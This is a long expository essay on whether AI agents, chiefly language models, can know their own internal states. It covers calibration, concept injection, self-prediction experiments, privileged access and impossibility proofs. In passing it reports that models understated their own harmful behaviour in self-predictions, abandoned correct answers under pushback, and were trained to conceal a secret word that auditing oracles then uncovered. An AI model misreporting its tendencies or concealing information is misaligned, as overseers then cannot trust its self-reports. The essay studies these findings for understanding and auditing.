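# Self-knowledge and self-models in learning agents under uncertainty

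## Agents, internal states and models of oneself

An artificial agent has self-knowledge when it has accurate information about itself and obtained that information in a way that depends on the fact in question. Work on self-knowledge comes from several disciplines. Philosophers have argued about how people know their own minds since at least 1690, when John Locke described a faculty so like perception that one might call it "internal Sense" (*Introspection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Formal epistemologists ask what a reasoner can consistently believe about its own beliefs, and psychologists measure how closely people's confidence follows their accuracy. In the 2020s, computer scientists began investigating similar questions in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

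In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) calls a system an agent to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour across a range of environments to reach coherent goals. Agency is therefore a matter of degree. A chess program, for example, has some agency, but only when playing chess. An agent's *internal state* is what is happening inside it at a given moment, such as the numbers passing through a neural network or the probability it attaches to a claim. None of these definitions requires an agent to have experiences. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly treat awareness in machines as a functional capacity that tests can measure, and leave consciousness as an unsolved philosophical problem.

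### A two-part agent

Suppose an agent answers factual questions, and when asked for the capital of Australia it prints "Canberra, 80%". The agent has two parts. The *answerer* takes the question and produces the answer and the probability. The *reporter* takes questions about the answerer, such as "How sure was that?" or "How did you arrive at it?", and replies in words. The reporter might have access to the answerer's internal states, or it might only read the printed reply, as any bystander could. If it has access, it is a *monitor*, meaning a component whose inputs are states of another component of the same agent and whose outputs describe, judge or steer that component.

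The answerer's state when it settles on Canberra is *first-order*, since it concerns the world. If the agent also has a state representing its judgement about Australia as shaky, that state is *second-order*, because it concerns another state of the same agent. The 80% is a *credence*, the probability an agent assigns to a claim. Strictly, it is about Canberra, though it looks like a remark the agent makes about itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied the two kinds of question separately in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, which is a question about the world even when the model itself proposed the answer. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a given question, which is a question about the model. They noted that a model might instead learn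 how hard a question is for everyone, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent that assigns 80% probability to each of a thousand answers is calibrated at that level if 800 of them are right. A single answer cannot show whether the agent is calibrated. Calibration does not require a second-order state, since a printed table of how often it rains in each month can be perfectly calibrated without containing any information about itself.

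A *self-report* is any statement an agent makes about itself, whether or not it is true and however it was produced. "I checked an atlas" is a self-report even if the agent has no atlas. A *self-model* is an internal representation of itself that an agent uses. For example, if an agent stores a table that reads "geography 90%, chemistry 50%" and consults it before attempting a question, the table is a self-model, even if its numbers are outdated and wrong.

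Self-knowledge requires a report to depend on the internal state it describes, as well as being correct. A reporter meets this requirement if it reads the value 0.8 from the answerer's memory and prints "80%", and would have printed "60%" had the value been 0.6. A reporter that always prints "80%" will sometimes be correct, but it never knows the value. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a subtler case of the same fault, in which a chatbot correctly says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because it was trained to say so.

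### Gauges and logs

By this standard, even very simple systems can have self-knowledge. A phone's battery gauge gives the phone accurate information about its own charge, and the reading falls because the charge falls. A program's error log has an entry for line 212 because line 212 failed. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* lists battery levels, free memory and processing traces among the simple forms of awareness that machines already have. The report, an account of a meeting that the American defence research agency held in 2004, reserves the term "explicit self-awareness" for systems with a full self-model in a form that their general reasoning can use. Self-monitoring, according to the report, needs no general reasoning and is found in both operating systems and insects.

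The gauge is an easy case because an engineer knew in advance which quantity mattered and attached a sensor to it. When an agent learns its way of working from data, nobody decides where in its network the doubt about Australia will be represented, or whether it will be represented in any one place.

### Five things to be right or wrong about

An agent can know at least five different things about itself, so the question of whether it knows itself has no single answer.

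| What there is to know | The fact about the answerer | The reporter's statement | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present computation | "Sydney" was ahead until late in the process | "Canberra was the only candidate" | No |
| Credence | 0.8 for Canberra | "80%" | Yes |
| Competence | Gets 60% of capitals right | "I get nearly all capitals right" | No |
| Learned habits | Drops a correct answer three times in ten when a user objects | "I stand by correct answers" | No |
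| Which system it is | Release 2.1 | "Release 2.1" | Yes |

An agent can know its own credence perfectly and still be wrong about how often it succeeds. For example, it may correctly report that it is 80% confident of success when its actual success rate is far from 80%.

Philosophers would not classify all five under introspection. On the usual account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can introspect only their own current or very recent mental states, and few would say that someone who learns they are angry by looking in a mirror has introspected. An agent's present computation and credences might qualify, though even people cannot introspect the early stages of vision. Competence and habits look more like character traits, which most contemporary philosophers think people cannot introspect directly. An agent could therefore know a good deal about itself without any introspection,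 for instance by studying its own track record.

### How a language model works

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, and understanding it requires knowing roughly how they work. A language model continues text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Some parts of the layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the list to a shared memory. At the bottom of the stack, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. At the top, the program converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities for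 what comes next, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's *activations*.

The model learns the rules that its layers follow, and nobody writes them. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, using a procedure that repeatedly adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, to improve its predictions of the next token. Further training then makes the model an assistant. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every token. A model's computation and credence at a given moment are therefore properties of its activations. Its competence and habits follow from its weights, and no single pass through the layers shows them in full.

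A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that is, to a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. The recipe in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is short. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer on the last token. Do the same for 100 unrelated nouns, and subtract their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{baseline}}$$

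What remains stands for bread. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it is a vector of 5,376 numbers. To put the concept into the model from outside, the experimenter adds the vector at the same layer while the model is busy with something else:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here α sets the strength. This is called *activation steering*, or *concept injection* when the experimenter then asks the model what it notices. A pair of prompts is also enough to compute a vector. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* got a vector for "all caps" by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capitals.

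Changing such patterns changes the model's answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the internal pattern for Texas and switched on the one for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude silently thought of a sport and then had to name it. When the researchers replaced its "soccer" pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby.

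Steering experiments have also found something like the two-part agent inside a single network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence, to test when that confidence is formed. If the model computes it only on request, the line break straight after the answer should hold no information about confidence, because, they argue, the model has no indication yet that a request will follow. Yet adding a high-confidence direction at that line break raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. Stated confidence in a confident answer also fell when its line-break activations were replaced with those from a doubtful one. The model seems to form an assessment as it finishes answering, store it, and read it out later. Restoring that one position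 after damage to the answer recovered only part of the stated confidence, so other routes probably contribute.

### What language models get right and wrong about themselves

Models fail most plainly at reporting their present computation. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36+59, it used two parallel paths. One produced a rough total, somewhere near 92, and the other determined only that the last digit must be 5; together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without such a guide. This single example doesn't show how often such failures occur, and the tracing method gave satisfying results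 on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude can report some of its computation, as the rugby swap shows, though Anthropic estimates that the patterns in question make up less than a tenth of its internal activity.

Either the probability a language model assigns to the tokens of its answer or the confidence it states in words could count as its credence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Researchers disagree about which of the two is better calibrated, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers. So if a model states 80% where its token probability is 50%, it may have misread its own credence, or it may be reading some other internal estimate.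 The experiments of Kumaran and colleagues favour the second explanation for the models they studied, since the stored assessment explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

Language models tend to be better at judging which tasks they can solve than at judging how many. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate in advance their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished the tasks they could solve from those they could not at better than chance. This overconfidence led to poor decisions in a second experiment, where models accepted or declined contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models could solve about half the tasks. Their choices were roughly rational given the probabilities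 they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

Models are even worse at predicting their own habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) on nine evaluations, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was almost zero (+0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (+0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did. The only reliable effect of asking about the model itself was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

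What a model reports about itself also depends on how the question is asked. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in its recipes. About 90% of its ingredient lists then left out all five, up from 4% before training. When asked what it avoided, the trained model named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. But when asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, it gave answers that matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from each ingredient's overall rate. It is debatable how much self-knowledge this takes, because listing the ingredients is close to writing the recipe, and a model can do that without holding any rule about itself.

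A model may know its name but fail to recognize its own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a thousand texts, a hundred by each, and asked which model had written each one. Accuracy was near 10%, the level expected from guessing, and at least 94% of the guesses named the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. The same models generally knew their own family. Identifying one's own family seems to have become easier for models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found confusion about identity in 7 of 27 models, while in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, named the right family in 314 of 320 trials. A model's output can also be enough for others to identify it. Using only one-word answers, the method in *Forty Questions* (2026)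 matched 92 of 96 online services to the model they claimed to run.

A fact about an agent is also of little use to it if the agent does not realise that the fact is about itself. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who notices that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and later realises that he is that person. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send users regular updates, but send none because it does not know that it is one of them.

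### Three questions

The results on habits show how hard it is to establish that an agent knows its internal states from within, because a correct prediction proves little if an outsider could have made it. The stronger claim is that the agent has *privileged access*, a way of learning about its own states that is better than any available to an outsider with the same public evidence and the same effort.

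It is unclear whether such knowledge needs a separate monitor. The two-part agent can be built with one. Gemma has no component labelled "reporter", but its stated confidence still draws on something it stored a few tokens earlier, so it is not obvious how separate the monitor has to be, or whether "part" is the right word for it.

For an uncertain agent that keeps learning to have self-knowledge, its credences should fit with its beliefs about those credences, and its self-model has to keep up with changes in the agent. Blandfort and Pawar ran into the second difficulty when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each ended up partly describing itself as it had been before training.

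## When a self-report counts as self-knowledge

A report about oneself can be true by luck, because of training, or by inference from evidence anyone could see. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tries to exclude all three with four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. He intends them as conditions for introspective awareness, a stronger notion than self-knowledge. A battery gauge meets the conditions of accuracy and grounding, and these are enough for it to register its own charge. Internality and metacognitive representation concern how the state leads to the report, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

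### Lindsey's four conditions

A self-report is accurate if its description is true of the state it describes. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini, Google's language model, for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do. Other steps are harder to dismiss, since "choosing" a rhyme scheme might loosely describe how the first couplet shaped the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still think it far more likely that Gemini was imitating the way people write about their writing.

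A self-report is grounded if it would have been different had the state it describes been different. The chatbot that says "I am a transformer" only because of its training is accurate, but its report isn't grounded. The report does depend indirectly on the architecture, since developers who had built something else would have trained the model to say something else. But that dependence came through what the developers knew, and it ended when training did. Comșa and Shanahan exclude such cases by requiring that a report rest on the model's internal activity at the time it makes the report. Concept injection tests for grounding directly by changing the state while keeping the question and the training the same.

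Internality means that the model's description of its state does not depend on reading its own output. Suppose an experimenter steers a model so strongly towards one concept that it keeps bringing the concept up. After a few sentences, the model says that it seems obsessed. This remark is accurate, and it is grounded because the model would not have made it without the steering. But the model reached it by reading its own text, as anyone else could have. Someone who learns that they are angry by seeing their scowl in a mirror likewise has self-knowledge, because the scowl depends on the anger, but has not introspected.

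Lindsey illustrates the need for metacognitive representation with a model stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The report is accurate, a different stimulus would have changed it, and the word could not have been inferred from the earlier output. But the model did not register its own state at any point before saying the word. Lindsey therefore requires the description to come from an internal representation of the state, something like "a thought about love", rather than from turning the state straight into a word. He does not show directly that any model has such representations. He tests for them indirectly by asking questions such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" would not by itself make the model answer "yes".

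This last condition is too strong for self-knowledge in general. The reporter that reads the answerer's credence from memory and prints it has self-knowledge, although it only converts a state into words. Metacognitive representation matters for the further claim that an agent recognises the state as its own.

### Inferring one's own temperature

The disagreement over internality has centred on one example, the *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly a program picks the next token from a language model's probabilities. At low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and at high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. The model has no direct access to the setting, and it cannot have learned the current value in training because users can change it with every request.

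Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They call this definition "lightweight" because it does not require the model's access to be immediate or special. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its report. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, though they note that the model's judgement was not always right.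 They add that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the reading when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. A correct answer would satisfy the definition, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. They instead call a process introspective only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that asking a model about its sampling temperature has no benefit if an outsider can judge it just as well from the same sentence.

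They also repeated the temperature task with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at 21 settings between 0 and 2. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (0.5 or below) or a high one (1.5 or above). Models judging their own sentences did no better than models judging another model's, and neither did better than chance.

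*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research from November 2026, lists this result among the evidence against privileged access. The result is good evidence that these models had no inside information about their temperature. It doesn't show that an outsider can match a model that does know its own state, because here neither the models nor the outsiders knew the temperature. Temperature is also an odd test of self-knowledge, since the setting acts on the network's output after the last layer. A model could detect it from inside if the text kept containing tokens to which the model had given low probability, but nothing in the results suggests that these models did.

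The two teams disagree less than it seems. When a model correctly infers its temperature from its own text, it has self-knowledge of the mirror kind. This kind doesn't involve privileged access, but it can be useful. Comșa and Shanahan suggest, for example, that a model could estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and checking how similar the answers are.

### Better than which outsider?

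In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing one's own current mental states that differs from the way others know them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without having to watch what you do. A difference between ways of knowing is hard to measure, so experimenters measure whether the model does better than an outsider. The result then depends on what they give the outsider.

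In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give the outsider records of the model's behaviour. On their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. They tested this with hypothetical questions. For example, they asked a model for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

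Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's own. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

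A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without asking it anything more about itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is some of the paper's best evidence, because a model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour.

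The advantage had limits. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name they would give a story's main character. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% against 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would say and then computing the property in question. That would explain the failures on reviews and stories, which are too long for a model to work out before it produces the first token.

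If they are right about the mechanism, the result may not meet the condition on computation. An outsider who can run Llama on "Near the summits of Mount" can read the second character of its output, and this takes about as much computation as asking Llama. Binder and colleagues themselves say that anyone who wants to know what a model would do could run it. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* excludes this case from privileged access by giving the outsider equal resources for training and use, and access to the model's inputs and outputs. Song and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access, so it is unclear how much they would let the outsider do. The experiment shows that Llama had information about itself that GPT-4o could not extract from thousands of examples, but it leaves open whether Llama knew anything that a person running it would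 not.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different difficulty. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even if it never looks inward. To separate resemblance from access, they compared models with near-copies of themselves. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For two sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's implicit preference as

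$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They measured its explicit preference, ΔMeta, by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If model A introspects, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of model B, even when B is nearly identical to A.

Song and colleagues found that, for the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, a model's stated judgements correlated no better with its own probabilities than with those of a near-copy. The correlation within a single model never exceeded 0.25. After adjusting for similarity between models, they found that models tracked their own probabilities slightly less well than the similarity predicted. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for strings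 of random words, which have no correct next word that could make the models agree. The models had answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task.

The two results are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models without further training and Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after training. Later work is divided. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021) without any special training, but they did not compare the models with near-copies of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped third parties predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families of models did, even when those models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026),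 two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data.

### Models that learn to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own activations rather than predict their own behaviour, using the results of standard interpretability tools as the correct answers. They asked the models what kind of text activates a given direction, how replacing one activation with another would change the output, and whether removing part of the prompt would change the answer. To ask about a direction, they fed its vector into the explaining model as though it were a token.

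The table gives the scores of several explainers on the activations of one target, Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how closely their descriptions matched reference descriptions of directions they had not seen. The second column is from a harder test and shows how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted where those activations would be strong. Both columns are scaled to 100.

| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations |
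|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (another family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the nearest known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

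Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because the target explained itself better than a much larger model did. The table also supports a more modest explanation, that a model is best at interpreting activations in its own format. The larger Llama uses longer lists of numbers and needs an extra layer to translate the target's activations into its own format. Training that layer in advance nearly tripled the larger model's score on whole activations. The target's predecessor, which shares most of the target's format, did as well as the target itself.

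In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li accepts that the shared format is part of the advantage and treats it as a reason to expect privileged access, because an outsider has to learn what the model already has. That is a fair reply by the cost condition, but it gives the same privilege to a predecessor, and nobody supposes that people have privileged access to their siblings' minds. Calling this self-access is also a problem because the experimenters took each vector from a frozen copy of the target and gave it to a retrained copy, so even the "self" in the first row was reading a state that it was not in. Li and colleagues say that they use "self-explaining" loosely.

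*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea as an auditing tool and makes no claim to self-knowledge. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer ordinary questions about activations inserted into its prompt. In one test, the activations came from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle, which came from the same base model, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing interpretability method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, which would be a hidden failure of internality. This is less likely to explain the secret-word result, because the words did not appear in the text.

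*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) lists a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) among successful attempts to train models to report internal states. The study did not use inserted vectors. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh features in particular ways when making choices, and the models could then describe how much weight they gave each feature, although they had not seen these descriptions in training. This is closer to ordinary self-report, but it still doesn't require the model to inspect anything, because if training created a representation of something like "the assistant cares most about price", that representation could produce both the choices and the description of them.

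### Whose state is it?

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that all this work leaves out the subject who is supposed to introspect. Introspection takes time, so the subject has to last long enough to do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a subject lasts through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires, each causing the next in the right way. Zakharova finds no such chains in a chatbot. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and the steps are connected by a written record that the system rereads each time. She points out that a character in a novel may keep a diary full of self-examination without introspecting.

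Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. A model given another model's conversation would continue it as if it were its own, so a report about an earlier turn may describe a different system. They therefore had the model write the sentence and report on it within a single response. Zakharova concedes that a subject that exists for only one pass through the network could conceivably introspect. Within a response, later tokens also draw on the activations from earlier ones and not only on their text, as Gemma's stated confidence did in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. A model's competence and habits depend on its weights, which outlast any conversation. The objection therefore limits which states a report can be about, and a report on what the model was "thinking" three turns ago needs more support than one about the answer it has just given.

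Her other main objection concerns mistaken identity. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker held that if I am aware of my hunger in the usual way, I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. Zakharova argues that this doesn't hold for a model judging its temperature. The model relies on public text, and another model's text would have led it to the same kind of conclusion, so there is always room to doubt that the high temperature is its own. She compares it to a person who rereads a paragraph they wrote about elephants and decides that they must have been anxious, when they could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way.

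This is right about the temperature case, but such reports already fail internality. A report that draws on activations through the network's own connections can't mistake another system's states for its own, because those connections lead only to the network's own states. This protection comes from the connections, not the information they carry. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a person whose apparent memories come from someone else's past. An activation oracle is a real device of this kind, since it describes whatever activations an experimenter supplies. An artificial agent's immunity to misidentification therefore depends on how someone has connected its parts, which an engineer can check.

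Zakharova also objects that the lightweight account would count any self-regulating system as introspecting. This is a good reason to distinguish self-knowledge from introspection, but it gives us no reason to deny that a battery gauge has self-knowledge.

### A checklist

Self-knowledge requires only accuracy and grounding. Internality and correct ownership are needed before anyone can say that the agent knows its state from within, and privileged access is a further claim that needs its own comparison. A lasting subject drops out as a general requirement. Metacognitive representation remains only for the claim that an agent recognises a state as its own. Each condition comes with a check:

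1. Accuracy: measure the state without relying on the report, and compare the two.
2. Grounding: change the state, leave the question and the training as they were, and see whether the report changes to match.
3. Internality: remove every clue to the state from the text, or plant misleading ones, and see whether the report still follows the state.
4. Ownership: trace where the reporter's information comes from, and see whether the agent claims another system's output or activations as its own.
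5. Privileged access: compare the agent with outsiders that have the same public evidence and equal resources, include a near-copy of the agent among them, and specify whether they may run the agent.
6. Metacognitive representation: ask something about the state that the agent cannot answer by turning the state directly into words.

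## Whether a system can describe its own complete state

The six checks apply to one report about one state, so an agent could pass them all for its 80% confidence in the answer Canberra and know nothing else about itself. According to several proofs from physics, logic and computer science, no agent could pass them for everything going on inside it at once. The proofs make different assumptions, and readers can easily take them to prove more than they do.

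### Counting states

Suppose a machine has three bits of memory. The first bit belongs to the answerer and holds its answer to a yes/no question. The other two belong to the reporter and serve as its record of the machine's state. The machine has 2³ = 8 possible states, but the record has only 2² = 4 possible values, so some states must share a record. Each record fits exactly two states. For example, the record 01 fits both 001 and 101.

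The obvious remedy is a bigger record. A third recording bit gives eight records, enough for the eight states of the old machine. But the new bit is also part of the machine, which now has 16 states. If a machine has *n* bits and *k* of them form the record, the number of states per record is

$$\frac{2^n}{2^k} = 2^{\,n-k}$$

and this is at least 2 as long as a single bit remains outside the record.

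*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) shows the same thing in a toy model of classical particles. An observer in this model measures an object with one of its own particles, whose unknown momentum disturbs the reading. It can try to correct the reading by measuring that momentum with another of its particles, but the second particle's unknown momentum causes a new disturbance, so adding particles moves the uncertainty without removing it.

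The count assumes that all eight states can occur. If the machine's wiring always copies the answerer's bit into the first recording bit, only 000, 001, 110 and 111 are possible. Each of these has a different record, so the record identifies the complete state as long as the wiring works. The record can't reveal a wiring fault, however. If a fault puts the machine in state 010, the record is 10, and the reporter will conclude that the state is 110. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) makes a similar point about physical observers. What an observer can learn from a record depends on background knowledge about how the record was made and which starting states were possible.

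### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. An observer in this sense can be any physical system that keeps a record, such as a detector or a computer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, and it does not matter whether the system develops deterministically or partly by chance. It rests on three assumptions:

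- The observer is only part of the system, so something outside it can vary while its own state stays the same.
- The observer's own state carries its record.
- The state in question is the one the system is in while the observer holds the record.

Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, restates the theorem using a "restriction" map, which takes each state *S* of the whole system to the state *R*(*S*) of the observer within it. The proof then runs as follows:

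1. By the first assumption, the whole system has two different states, *S*₁ and *S*₂, with *R*(*S*₁) = *R*(*S*₂).
2. The observer is therefore in the same state in both cases, and by the second assumption it has the same record.
3. Whatever it concludes from its record about the present state, it concludes the same in both cases. It cannot tell *S*₁ from *S*₂.

*Where Proof Ends* (2026) says that for an observer to register the difference, "the record would have to differ from itself". The proof doesn't rely on counting, so it also covers systems with infinitely many states, where counting doesn't help because an infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a part of itself. *On the Inherent Incompleteness of Scientific Theories* (Mathen, 2004) likens Breuer's proof to Kurt Gödel's, which used a self-referring statement to show that arithmetic contains truths its axioms cannot prove. But the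 steps above require only that the observer be smaller than the system containing it, and they involve no paradox.

Breuer's theorem rules out distinguishing *all* states of a system from inside it. The three-bit machine can still distinguish 001 from 010, because their records differ. A reporter with enough memory could also distinguish every state of the answerer, because the answerer does not contain the reporter, but it could not distinguish every state of the two together.

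One way to avoid the first assumption is to count the observer's entire state as its record. Gonda and colleagues include such observers in their particle model and interpret them as having complete self-knowledge. This is a very weak kind of self-knowledge, since a stone also has a complete record of itself by this standard. These observers can still learn at most half of another object's variables if they have only partial information about the initial state of their measuring equipment.

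### A property the observer cannot detect

Self-reference is another obstacle, besides lack of room. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) models an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating "yes" or "no". The observer detects a property perfectly if it indicates "yes" whenever the property is present and "no" whenever it is absent. Aerts then asks whether an observer can detect its own perfection. He assumes that for every state in which the observer tests for a property, there is another in which it gives the opposite answers. When an observer in such an inverted state examines itself, it should answer that it is not perfect. But that answer is correct, which seems to make the observer perfect, so it should have answered "yes". Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

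His proof seems to confuse being a perfect observer of some property with correctly detecting whether one is. A simpler version, based on a scheme used by Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, avoids the problem. Let *o*(*s*, *m*) be the answer an observer gives when it is in state *m* and examines state *s*. Say that a state has property D if an observer in that state answers "no" when it examines itself. Now suppose that in some state *d* the observer detects D perfectly. Then for every state *s*,

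$$o(s,d)=\text{yes} \iff o(s,s)=\text{no}$$

When the observer in state *d* examines itself, *s* is *d*, and the formula becomes

$$o(d,d)=\text{yes} \iff o(d,d)=\text{no}$$

which is impossible, so there is no such state. This is called a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each examining state and a column for each examined state, the answers *o*(*s*, *s*) lie on the diagonal. Unlike the count, it makes no reference to the size of the observer's record, so extra memory would not help.

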